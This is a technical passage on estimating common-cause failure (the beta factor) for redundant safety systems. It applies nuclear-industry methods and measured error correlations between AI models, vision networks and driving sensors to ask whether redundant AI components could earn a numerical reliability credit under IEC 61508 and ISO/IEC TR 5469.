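The Idaho researchers have published several versions of the method. *An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems* (2021) combined an estimate of software failure probability with a beta factor. In 2022, Bao and colleagues left validation and uncertainty analysis to future work. In *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment* (2024), Shorthill, Chen and colleagues keep a scoring table for software and extend the method to failures shared between different systems, which might have an input, a functional requirement or a design in common. This extension could help assess whether backups are independent. Shorthill and colleagues describe their analyses as demonstrations that use limited design and test information and do not fully reflect any specific control system.

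*A Web-Based Tool for Quantitative Risk Assessment of Digital I&C Systems*, by Wang, Shorthill and colleagues, describes an application that combines the software estimate and the common-cause model for projects with little data. The tool makes these methods easier to use, so validating them is more urgent, but nobody appears to have compared the table's β values with observed software failures.

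In a study for the NRC, *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*, Liu and Ma (2026) examine operating records from digital control systems in American nuclear plants. Such records can show which kinds of shared failure occur, and might reveal that a scoring table is badly wrong.

### A complex channel and a simple one

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) starts with the example of the Sizewell B reactor, which has two protection systems, either of which can shut it down. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it has no faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so an assessor might reasonably believe, though not with certainty, that it has no design faults.

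Let channel A be the complex one, with a PFD of p_A. Channel B is simple, and p_B is the probability that it is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which a design fault would make it fail. The argument leaves out hardware failures, which an analyst can add separately. It has three steps:

1. The pair fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails every time A does. The pair's PFD is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
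3. Imperfection is a permanent property of B and does not vary from one demand to the next. Learning that B is imperfect therefore says nothing about whether A will fail on this particular demand, so the two probabilities can be multiplied.

The result is

PFD of the pair ≤ p_A × p_B

The third step doesn't work for two failure probabilities, because both channels tend to fail on the same difficult demands. The probability that both fail is therefore the product of the two probabilities plus an unknown covariance.

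Suppose, for example, that A fails on one demand in 1,000, that one in 100 programs developed like B has a fault, and that a faulty B fails on exactly the same demands as A. Averaged over all programs developed like B, B's PFD is 0.01 × 0.001, or 10⁻⁵. Multiplying the two PFDs gives 10⁻⁸ for the pair. But A fails whenever B does, so the pair's PFD is actually 10⁻⁵, a thousand times higher. Multiplying p_A by p_B gives 0.001 × 0.01, or 10⁻⁵, which is correct even in this worst case.

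### Doubts that affect both channels

Assessors don't know p_A and p_B, and their beliefs about the two may be linked. If A fails in testing, they may suspect that the developers misunderstood what the plant needs, and trust B less. Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that the requirements are good, with p_A at 0.0001 and p_B at 0.001, or poor, with p_A at 0.0019 and p_B at 0.019. The averages are 0.001 and 0.01, which multiply to 10⁻⁵, but the average of the product is 1.8 × 10⁻⁵.

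Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a term, C, for the probability of a fault common to both channels, such as a mistaken safety requirement. They assume that such a fault makes the pair certain to fail:

PFD of the pair ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

p_A and p_B are the assessor's estimates for the case where no common fault exists. Littlewood and Rushby use the illustrative values C = 10⁻⁵, p_A = 10⁻³ and p_B = 10⁻², which give a limit of about 2 × 10⁻⁵. β for channel A is then at most 2%, and half of that comes from C. Improving both channels to 10⁻⁴ reduces p_A × p_B to 10⁻⁸, but the limit only falls to about 10⁻⁵.

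British nuclear guidance recommends claiming a failure probability of no less than 10⁻⁵ for common-cause faults, and Littlewood and Rushby take their value of C from limits of this kind. Bao and colleagues calculated a failure probability of 1.27 × 10⁻⁶ for their entire trip system, about an eighth of that limit. An assessor who accepted the limit would not accept their result, whatever value of β the software table gave.

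An incident that Littlewood and Rushby describe supports such caution. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped for lack of fuel, although other tanks held plenty. Two computers controlled the transfer of fuel, and the one judged healthier could not send its commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer used its output only if both control computers had failed. Both the control and the warning failed because they relied on the same mistaken idea of what makes a computer healthy.

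*Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) addresses the same uncertainty about the two probabilities. Littlewood and Rushby summarise an approach by Littlewood and Povyakalo as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that p_B is too, the combined PFD is below 10⁻⁸ with at least 85% confidence. This holds even if the assessor's beliefs about p_A and p_B are dependent, but it doesn't limit how high the PFD could be within the remaining 15% of doubt.

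### Objections to the argument

However, p_B is also a judgement. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible after formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification) and extensive testing, but admit that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities. Evidence from past projects would be hard to collect, because 99% confidence that fewer than one in 100 similar programs is faulty would require about 460 programs, all known to be fault-free.

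Still, p_B is better suited to judgement than a software β. A proof is direct evidence about whether B has a fault, but inspecting how two programs were developed cannot show how far their failing inputs overlap. A single failure in testing would also refute the claim that B is perfect, and Littlewood and Rushby would then require a complete replacement. By contrast, the Idaho table's β of 43% is compatible with almost any pattern of failures until a great many have occurred.

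A second channel that can act alone may act when it shouldn't. In 1997, an Airbus A300 stalled repeatedly and rolled so fast that a monitor classified the roll data as faulty. The resulting reset blanked the main flight displays while the pilots were trying to recover. The monitor met its requirements, so proving that its software met them would not have prevented this. Littlewood and Rushby calculate the risk of false alarms separately, and warn that the monitor may need a much lower probability of imperfection where a false alarm is dangerous.

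The argument also covers few systems. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, acknowledge that the product applies only where B is simple enough to be possibly perfect, and they study a channel that is only "quasi-perfect". Many safety functions need two complex channels, for which the covariance is still unknown. Sixteen processors with identical software have no separate channel B to which an assessor could apply the argument.

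## How often redundant AI models fail together

Researchers can put thousands of questions with known answers to two AI models and count how often both are wrong. AI models in published tests commonly err on 5% to 50% of the questions, which produces plenty of joint errors to count, whereas good control software fails too rarely for this method. Most studies report the overlap in errors as a correlation or an agreement rate, which an engineer has to convert before comparing it with the β of a pair of valves.

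### Two conditional failure rates

Suppose models A and B answer the same 1,000 questions. Each is wrong on 100 of them, both are wrong on 60, and on 36 of those 60 they give the same wrong answer. When A is wrong:

- B is also wrong with probability 60/100, or 60%
- B gives the same wrong answer with probability 36/100, or 36%

If the errors were independent, B would be wrong on only 10% of the questions that A misses, and the two would give the same wrong answer even less often.

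The 60% figure matters when the system needs at least one correct answer. A car with two pedestrian detectors, either of which can apply the brakes, fails to stop only if both miss the pedestrian. The 36% figure matters when disagreement triggers a safe fallback, as in the Gothenburg railway signals that turned red when two programs differed. The fallback misses only the 36 matching errors. It is triggered by the other 24 joint errors and by the 80 questions on which only one model is wrong. Undetected errors fall from 10% of questions to 3.6%, but the fallback operates on 10.4% of questions. For yes-or-no questions, two wrong answers always match, so the two rates are equal and comparing the answers catches no joint errors.

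### From joint errors to β

The beta model divides questions into those on which a shared cause makes both models fail and those on which each model fails independently. Let q be each model's error rate, π the fraction of questions with a shared cause, and R the fraction that both models answer correctly. Then:

π = 1 − (1 − q)² / R

β = π / q

In the example, at least one model is wrong on 140 of the 1,000 questions, so R is 86%. π is therefore 1 − 0.81/0.86, or 5.8%, and β is about 0.58. Shared causes account for 58 of the 60 joint errors and coincidence for the other two. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) applies the same model to groups of language models, but uses β for a different quantity, the rate at which every language model in the group is wrong.

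Some studies give only the error rate and the correlation ρ between the two models' errors. The same model then gives

β = ρ / (1 − q(1 − ρ))

In the example ρ is 0.56, slightly below β.

Engineers who work with hardware can usually skip this calculation. A transmitter with a PFD of 4.4 × 10⁻³ is so rarely down that coincidental double failures hardly matter, so if the first transmitter has failed, the chance that the second has too is practically β. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) uses a similar approximation for rare failures of vision networks. If each of two networks fails with probability p, the probability that both fail is about ρp + p². For the two models in the example, this gives 6.6% instead of 6%.

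The larger danger is reading the conditional rate as β. Two independent models that each err on 40% of questions have a conditional rate of 40% and a β of zero. A conditional rate of 60% implies very different values of β at different error rates:

| Error rate of each model | β if the conditional rate is 60% |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 60% |
| 10% | 58% |
| 40% | 45% |
| 60% | 0% |

The hardware formula for the PFD also adds the probabilities of shared and independent failures, which assumes that the two never occur on the same question. At an error rate of 40%, the formula would give a β of 50% instead of 45%.

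A β calculated this way measures how much the models' errors overlap, not what caused the overlap, because Eckhardt and Lee showed that differences in question difficulty alone produce joint errors. It also has sampling error. With 60 joint errors among 100, the 95% range for the conditional rate is 50% to 69%. If each model had made only 10 errors, six of them shared, the range would be 31% to 83%.

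### Matching wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two gave the same wrong answer to questions both got wrong. The average was 42% on Hugging Face, compared with 13% if models picked wrong options at random, and 60% on HELM, compared with 33%. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM matched more often than chance.

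In the worked example, 36 of the 60 joint errors match, which gives the same 60% match rate as the HELM average. β can't be calculated from this rate because it doesn't measure how often B is wrong when A is wrong. A pair with only five joint errors, three of them matching, would also have a 60% match rate.

Some pairs of models on HELM gave the same answer almost every time both were wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer both missed about 22% of the questions, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models. When both were wrong, more accurate models also matched more often. The match rate on HELM was about 5.5 percentage points higher when either model's accuracy was one standard deviation higher.

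Random choice is a weak baseline, because question writers make some wrong options more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this. They tested 38 models (703 pairs) on ten benchmarks and asked each question five times. Their raw measure is the chance that both models give the same wrong answer when at least one is wrong. In the worked example this is 36/140, or 26%. They then subtracted the overlap expected given the two models' error rates and how often other models' wrong answers coincide on the same question.

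On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the raw measure ranged from 2.1% to 46.5% in four example pairs chosen from across the distribution. If the two models in each pair had equal error rates, the chance that B repeats A's wrong answer was 2% to 4% for the least similar pair and 47% to 63% for the most similar. After the correction, which sets full agreement at 1 and chance agreement at 0, the averages for groups of pairs were mostly between 0.09 and 0.17. Much of the raw agreement therefore comes from tempting wrong options, but some remains after correcting for them.

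On other tests, models give the same wrong answer much more often. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when several of the 15 models it tested missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A fallback that triggers when models disagree would catch few of those errors.

### Similarity as models improve

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) starts from an existing measure called error consistency. This is the amount by which the fraction of questions that two models both get right or both get wrong exceeds the fraction expected by chance, divided by the largest possible excess. In the worked example, the models are both right or both wrong on 92% of questions, against 82% by chance, so error consistency is 10/18, or 0.56. For models with equal accuracy, error consistency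 is the same as ρ, and an analyst can convert it into β.

Error consistency treats two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel and colleagues therefore developed CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), which counts only matching answers as agreement and can use the probabilities that models assign to each option. CAPA for the worked example is 0.44 with four options and no probabilities. Goel and colleagues also found that leading models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable, which matches the pattern on HELM. Replacing both models with better ones could therefore raise β, even if joint errors become rarer.

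The overlap also matters when the second model reviews the first one's work. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge, without an answer key, the answers of 39 others to open-ended versions of 8,707 exam questions. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy (correlations between 0.35 and 0.65). One large Qwen model accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

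### Language models in 2026

The best data for deriving a β come from Chen, who tested up to 67 models from 21 developers that were on the market in June 2026. Six of these had similar accuracies (74% to 86.5%) on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, and the correlation between their errors was 0.42. This implies that when one of the six is wrong, a second is also wrong 50% to 57% of the time, and that β is between 46% and 49%.

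Repeated answers from a single model had a correlation of 0.80. At an error rate of about 14%, this gives a β of 82%, so running the same model twice is close to having one channel. β is below the 100% expected of identical programs with identical inputs because a language model picks its words partly at random, so it sometimes gets a question right on one try and wrong on the next.

Other studies from 2026 measure the correlation between numerical errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models to estimate unknown quantities. On its main data set, the errors in two answers had a correlation of 0.91 when the answers came from the same model and 0.59 when they came from different models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions,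 compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters.

Calculating β from these correlations requires deciding how large an error counts as a failure. The forecasting figure probably also overstates what the models share. Both models' errors are measured from the same outcome, so an unforeseeable event makes both wrong in the same direction even if they reasoned independently. The same is true of human forecasters, but the human figure comes from different studies and questions.

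### Redundant perception networks

Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small neural networks to recognise handwritten letters (the EMNIST data set) and everyday objects and animals (CIFAR10). They varied whether the two networks had the same training images, architecture and method of setting the initial weights. Even when all three differed, the errors of the letter networks had a correlation of 0.58. Each network was wrong on 10.4% of the images, so when one was wrong the other was also wrong 62% of the time, and β was about 61%. For the CIFAR10 networks that differed in all three ways, the error rate was 33.7%, the correlation was 0.65 and β was about 74%.

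In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) ran seven object detectors on 2,000 images from a driving simulator, which is closer to real use than simple academic tasks are. For each of the 21 pairs, they report the share of objects on which both detectors are wrong and the share on which at least one is. These shares are enough to calculate β if the two detectors err equally often, because half their sum is the pair's average error rate.

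The results range from 24% for a pair called FCOS and SSD to 76% for two versions of the YOLO detector. Two cameras 30 cm apart, both feeding the same YOLO model, give about 79%. The table compares these pairs with the earlier ones:

| Pair | Error rate of each | Other also wrong | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS and SSD detectors | 20% | 36% | 24% |
| Language models of similar accuracy | 14–26% | 50–57% | 46–49% |
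| Letter networks, separate data and design | 10% | 62% | 61% |
| CIFAR10 networks, separate data and design | 34% | 77% | 74% |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n detectors | 19% | 77% | 76% |
| One language model, asked twice | about 14% | 83% | 82% |

All of these figures are above the 11% to 20% that SINTEF's researchers suggested for valves, detectors and transmitters on Norwegian installations. The comparison is rough because the hardware figures describe much rarer failures.

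The FCOS and SSD pair also shows that 1/β overstates the benefit of redundancy at such error rates. Redundancy reduces the average error rate of 19.6% to a joint rate of 7.1%, a factor of 2.8. With a β of 24%, the reduction could be up to a factor of 4.2 if coincidences were negligible, but they account for about a third of the joint errors.

A β for detectors also depends on what counts as an error. Nagao and Machida count both missed objects and false detections as errors, and they treat a detection as correct only if its box overlaps the true box enough. For a braking function, it is much more dangerous for both detectors to miss a pedestrian than for both to draw the box too wide. A β for missed pedestrians alone could be higher or lower than the values in the table.

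### Questions that every model misses

Some tests of large groups let an analyst check Fleming's assumption that a shared cause disables every copy, by comparing the best model's error rate with the rate at which all models are wrong. Dividing the second by the first gives the share of the best model's errors that every other model repeats:

| Test | Models | Best model wrong | All wrong | Share repeated by all |
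|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond, multiple choice | 52 | 15.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 9.5% | 1.6% | 17% |
| Word and logic puzzles | 9 | 25% | 6.7% | 27% |
| MATH-500, mathematics | 67 | 16.4% | 5.2% | 31% |
| Programming contests | 18 | 17.5% | 7.9% | 45% |

The puzzle figures come from *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), which tested nine models on 255 puzzles. The models scored between 28% and 75%, and all nine missed the same 17 puzzles. With those scores, fewer than five puzzles would be missed by all nine if their errors were independent. The other rows, except the one on law, come from Chen. The differences between tests are uncertain because the counts are small. For example, only five programming problems were missed by all 18 models.

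Pairwise figures are poor predictors of how often all the models fail together. On MATH-500, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.53, and every model erred on at least 16.4% of the problems. To match those figures, the basic beta model needs a shared cause that makes all 67 models fail on at least 9.4% of the problems. The actual rate was 5.2%, with a 95% range of 3.0% to 8.1%. Chen fitted a Gaussian copula, another standard statistical model, to the same pairwise data, and it predicted 2.1%. The beta model overestimates the rate here, as it did for groups of four components in nuclear plants, while the copula underestimates it.

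The answer format also has a large effect. When Chen gave the models 79 of the GPQA-Diamond questions without the answer options, average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%, and every model missed the same 10 questions (12.7%). With the options, there was no question that every model missed. Lucky guesses probably explain much of this difference. If 52 models all guess among four options, the chance that every one is wrong is about 3 in 10 million.

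Guessing can also lower the β measured for a pair of models. Suppose two models cannot answer the same 100 questions out of 1,000, guess among four options on those, and answer the rest correctly. Each will be wrong on about 75 questions, and both will be wrong on about 56, which gives a β of 74% even though the two models lack the answers to exactly the same questions. A β from a multiple-choice test may therefore be too low for a system that has to produce its own answers.

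Mistakes in the answer key have the opposite effect. If the key is wrong and both models are right, the test records a joint error with matching answers. *From Small to Large* (2026) lists 107 medical questions that all twelve of its models missed, and describes three that may be defective. One refers to a figure that the data set does not contain. In another, all the models chose assessing the patient and calling for help, while the answer key has checking the pulse.

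Errors in the answer key inflate β more when the models are more accurate. Suppose the key is wrong on 10 of 1,000 questions and both models answer those 10 correctly. In the worked example, removing those questions would lower β only from 58% to 53%. If each model had 20 recorded errors, 12 of them shared, removing the same 10 questions would lower β from 60% to 19%.

Wrong answer keys do not explain all of the overlap. The study of numerical estimates flagged 5.5% of its items as possible key errors, and removing them changed the average shared error per item by only 5.3%. Still, anyone deriving a β from a test on which models score almost perfectly should first check the questions that both models missed for key errors.

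### A failure rate that depends on the test

To use a β, an engineer also needs the component's own failure rate. Engineers can test whether a valve closes within the required time, but an AI model's failure rate can change several-fold depending on how they define success.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four closely related versions. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly. The same five answered every version correctly on every repeat for an average of 85.8% of families. Their failure rate is therefore 2% to 4% per prompt on a single try, and about 14% per family when any wrong answer counts as a failure.

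Part of this gap arises because more tries give more chances to fail. With four versions and at least two tries at each, a model that failed at random on 3% of tries would complete a family without error at most 78% of the time. The best models did better than that, which suggests their errors cluster on particular prompts.

Neither figure is a general failure rate for easy tasks. The researchers kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries, so the exam overrepresents prompts that models fail. Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, so a system that handles only text could do much better.

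Rewording a question has a similar effect. For the typical model in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), 64% of the failures on a set of school arithmetic problems turned into correct answers under at least one other wording, and 18% of the successes turned into failures. Operators will not phrase their requests exactly as a benchmark does, so a failure rate measured with one wording may not apply to their requests.

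Studies must also decide whether a missing answer counts as a failure. In *Puzzling-Bench*, Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7 each exceeded a ten-minute limit on 20 puzzles. Grok's accuracy was 55.0% with unanswered puzzles left out, but it fell to 50.6% after the researchers reran the test and recovered 26 of its answers. In a protection system that has to act in time, every timeout counts as an error. If hard questions make both models run out of time, leaving those questions out also removes joint failures from the count.

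These choices also affect how often two models fail together. With a β of 58%, two models that each fail 3% of the time fail together 1.8% of the time, and two that each fail 14.2% of the time fail together 8.6% of the time. This comparison assumes that β is the same under both definitions, which nobody can check from Kelly and colleagues' published scores because those scores are for individual models.

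## Whether redundant AI components could earn a numerical credit

A designer who builds a safety function around two AI models will want a β for the PFD formula. Annex D of IEC 61508 can't supply one, because its score covers only hardware, and there appears to be no comparable table for AI models. Engineers could measure β instead, since many models fail often enough for testers to count the joint failures. They disagree about how far such a count would apply once the models are in service.

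### What the standards allow

The main international guidance is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions. Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an unchanged national edition of it. The report sorts AI technology into three classes:

- Class I: engineers can develop and review it with existing functional safety standards.
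- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify extra methods that reduce the risk sufficiently.
- Class III: nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods.

One component can contain parts from several classes. The software libraries that run a neural network may be class I, while a deep learning model is more likely to be class II or III.

The third edition of IEC 61508 will use these classes. According to the draft scope of Part 1, which IEC circulated for comment, the standard applies directly to class I software and applies to class II software only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440. The scope does not include class III software. The draft scope of Part 3, on software, is less clear because IEC lists classes II and III after class I and refers readers to TS 22440, without stating whether the standard applies to those two classes in full.

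A note in the draft of Part 1 allows engineers to apply SILs to the hardware that runs software of any class. A designer could therefore obtain a β of 1% from Annex D for two computers that run the same network, but that value would cover only the electronics.

TS 22440 will have three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes a joint working group of AI and functional safety specialists. Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, was registered as a project in May 2024. Part 3 was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed its comment period in April 2026. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project listing, Part 1 sets requirements for methods, techniques and architectures, among other things. Neither this scope nor the scope of the guidance mentions a numerical credit for redundancy.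 If IEC publishes its third edition first, designers with class II software will have to wait for TS 22440.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) adapts the redundancy patterns of TR 5469 to vehicles. Its introduction explains that AI applications vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements, so developers are to construct a safety argument for each project instead. A fixed table of points would fit badly with that approach. ISO has listed the document for revision since February 2026.

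For redundant networks, TR 5469 suggests that engineers use simulation to demonstrate the absence of common-cause failures. However, simulation can only put an upper limit on how often the networks fail together. If two networks complete 10,000 simulated demands without a joint failure, testers can be 95% confident that the pair fails together on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such demands. According to Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), a consultant's review of the third edition, it is an open question how much statistical testing such software needs.

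### The case for a measured credit

Engineers can study a pair of models much more easily than a pair of pumps, because they can run two image models repeatedly on tens of thousands of identical scenes. TR 5469 accepts statistical evidence for a single AI system. An analyst can calculate a confidence limit on the system's error rate for a given distribution of inputs and use it in the justification for class II and III technology, even though they can't find a hard upper limit. The same method could be applied to a pair with little change.

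Suppose testers collect failures of model A and run model B on the same inputs. If B's conditional failure rate were 5%, B would succeed on all n of them with probability 0.95ⁿ. This first falls below 5% when n is 59 (0.95⁵⁹ = 4.85%). So if B succeeds on all 59, the testers can reject a conditional rate above 5% with 95% confidence. The number of demands this takes depends on how often A fails:

| Conditional rate to reject | Failures of A, none shared | Demands if A fails 1 in 100 | Demands if A fails 1 in 1,000 |
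|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10% | 29 | 2,900 | 29,000 |
| Above 5% | 59 | 5,900 | 59,000 |
| Above 1% | 299 | 29,900 | 299,000 |

At one failure per 1,000 demands, a conditional rate of 5% means a β of about 5%.

One shared failure does not have to rule out the credit. Testers who decide beforehand to allow one shared failure need 93 failures of A to support the same limit, and those who allow two need 124. Allowing some is wise, because a good pair can easily fail a test that allows none. If B's true failure rate when A fails is 1%, the chance of seeing no shared failure among 59 failures of A is only 55%.

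This calculation needs no fewer demands than testing the pair as a whole. If 59,000 demands produce no joint failure, testers can conclude with the same confidence that the pair's PFD is below 5.1 × 10⁻⁵, which is about 5% of 1 in 1,000.

The conditional rate becomes useful when somebody has already collected A's failures. An operator with a log of 59 failures from past service could test a new model B on only those 59 inputs instead of all 59,000 demands. The log must contain whatever data B needs as input, such as radar data if B uses radar.

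### Independence between driving sensors

Developers of automated cars have a strong incentive to claim more than a 5% limit allows. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe the methods behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks elsewhere. Demonstrating the safety of such a car through road testing alone would take a large fleet and many years, so Werling and colleagues propose designing a redundant system, measuring its components and calculating the risk of the whole system.

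Their simplified example has a camera, a lidar and a radar, and the car brakes if at least two of the three detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. A Bayesian estimate, which adds one to the number of misses and two to the number of encounters, gives failure probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the voted system fails with probability

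p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

Reaching the same estimate by testing the complete system would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure, about 100 times as much data as the calculation requires.

All of that saving comes from assuming independence. The same Bayesian estimate for the complete system, after 1,000 encounters without a failure, is 1/1002, or about 10⁻³. If the sensors have an average failure probability of 0.2% and a β of 5%, shared failures alone contribute 10⁻⁴, nine times the calculated total. Shared failures would contribute less than independent ones only if β were below about 0.5%, and 1,000 encounters with a total of three misses across the sensors can't show that.

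Werling and colleagues call the independence assumption a first analysis and justify it on the grounds that the sensors work on different physical principles. Later in their framework, they model dependence explicitly. For example, rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and also makes the road slippery, so treating the two effects as independent may underestimate the risk of a collision. Where joint data are scarce, they recommend drawing the causes as a network, with extra nodes for common causes and coupling factors.

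Modelling the weather can make a large difference. Suppose each of the three sensors misses 2% of pedestrians in heavy rain and about 0.1% otherwise, and heavy rain accounts for 5% of encounters, so the average is still about 0.2%. Even if the sensors fail independently within each kind of weather, the voted system fails five times as often as the simple calculation predicts. An analyst who models rain this way no longer has to include it in β, but β must still cover any shared causes that the network leaves out.

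Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, proposed a weaker condition than full independence in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Two subsystems are approximately independent if, for some constant c,

P(both fail) ≤ c × P(A fails) × P(B fails)

Mobileye's redundant design has one subsystem that uses cameras and another that uses radar and lidar. The condition is useful because the subsystems' failure probabilities still multiply, with c as an extra factor. If each subsystem fails on 1 in 100,000 demands and c is 10, both fail together on at most 1 in a billion. The different sensors give a physical reason to expect a small c, since darkness affects a camera much more than a radar.

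But a small c is a much stronger claim than it looks, because dividing both sides by P(A fails) shows that B's failure rate when A fails can be at most c times its ordinary failure rate. For the pair of letter-recognition networks whose errors overlapped in 62% of cases, c is only about 6 because each network is often wrong. For a pair with a β of 5%, c is about 50 if each subsystem fails on 1 in 1,000 demands, and about 5,000 if each fails on 1 in 100,000. Improving the subsystems without removing their shared causes of failure therefore raises c, so a value measured on today's sensors may be far too low for better ones.

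Testing the condition directly is no easier than testing the pair. If c is 10 and each subsystem fails on 1 in 100,000 demands, B's failure rate when A fails has to be below 0.01%. Ruling out a higher rate takes about 30,000 failures of A, none of them shared by B, and it would take about three billion demands to see that many. Butler and Finelli raised the same difficulty for conventional software, and changing c from 1 to 10 does not remove it. Developers can measure each subsystem's own failure rate with far fewer demands, but whether they can multiply the two rates then depends on the physical argument about sensors.

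### Objections to a credit

The most traditional objection is that a model's failures are systematic, so a β meant for random hardware failures does not apply. TR 5469 notes that many trained systems are deterministic in use, so the same input produces the same error every time. A failure probability still makes sense, as it does for ordinary software, but it depends as much on the inputs as on the models.

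That leads to a more serious problem, because test inputs may differ from real demands. Suppose model A misses 5% of pedestrians in fog and 0.05% in clear weather, and model B repeats 40% of A's misses in fog and 1% in clear weather. The conditional rate then depends on the share of fog in the test:

| Encounters in fog | B's conditional failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| 1% | 21% |
| 20% | 38.5% |

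If the car meets fog in 1% of encounters but the testers run it only in clear weather, the pair has a 55% chance of passing the 59-failure test, even though its true conditional rate in service is four times the limit.

Testers often change the mix of demands on purpose. TR 5469 recommends including more of the events that are rare but have severe consequences, so that their frequency in the test reflects the risk. This helps find dangerous failures, but it distorts a simple count. The analyst would have to estimate the conditional rate separately for each kind of demand and weight the results by the shares expected in service, which is possible only for conditions that were recorded.

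A's failures also have to be independent of one another. If A misses one pedestrian in ten consecutive video frames, B's success in those frames is closer to one success than to ten. If the 59 failures come from only six incidents, the 95% limit on the conditional rate rises from 5% to 39%. Testers can avoid this by counting incidents instead of frames, but the test then takes about ten times as long.

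Updates are another difficulty, because an installation with 100 demands a day needs about 19 months to collect 59,000, and its supplier may replace the model several times in that period. If a new version counts as a new program, as Littlewood and colleagues recommend for corrected software, the testers have to start again each time. TR 5469 already limits most safety-related uses to models that learn only during development. ISO/PAS 8800 also allows for changes affecting the evidence, with provisions for retraining, revalidation and renewed approval.

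This objection is weaker for AI components than for pumps, because engineers can run an updated image model on last year's recorded scenes overnight, whereas they can't repeat last year's demands on a new pump. Engineers need to keep those scenes from the people who train the model, because once developers have corrected A on the 59 logged failures, its success on them is poor evidence about new scenes. Recorded inputs are less useful for a model that controls the vehicle, because a different decision would change what the sensors see next.

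Shared training data can cause joint failures that the test doesn't detect. If the people who labelled the images overlooked pedestrians in wheelchairs, both models may learn to ignore them. If the same people labelled the test images, the test labels will also omit those pedestrians, and the test will record two correct answers. A larger test would not reveal the problem, but an independently labelled sample might, which is a good reason to include one before claiming any credit.

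Hostile inputs are the hardest case. TR 5469 describes deep networks as extremely sensitive to small changes in an image that look like random noise. An attacker who can alter a road sign will look for a change that defeats the system, and the same change may work on both models if they were trained on similar images. Failure counts from ordinary traffic put no limit on how often such attacks would succeed. It is sensible to leave attacks out of β and analyse them as a separate cause. The draft of IEC 61508 would require designers to consider malicious action in the hazard analysis, but IEC refers them to security standards for the countermeasures.

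β could still be measured despite these objections, but the measurement would need stated operating conditions, fixed versions of both models and independent labels, and it would have to exclude attacks. A general value for "two diverse AI models", of the kind the handbook gives for shutdown valves, would meet none of these conditions.

### What an AI checklist would need

Designers choose an architecture before both models exist, so a checklist could still be useful as a first estimate. TR 5469 lists eight kinds of diversity that could supply the questions:

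- development teams
- labelling rules
- formulations of the problem
- training data
- hardware
- sensors
- methods of self-checking
- the AI technology itself

The list does not rank these measures or show how much each one reduces joint failures. Assigning points by committee would repeat the weakness of Annex D, whose weights nobody can trace to evidence. This would be harder to justify for AI, because researchers can train many pairs of models that differ in chosen ways and count how often they fail together, an option Humphreys did not have with reactor protection systems.

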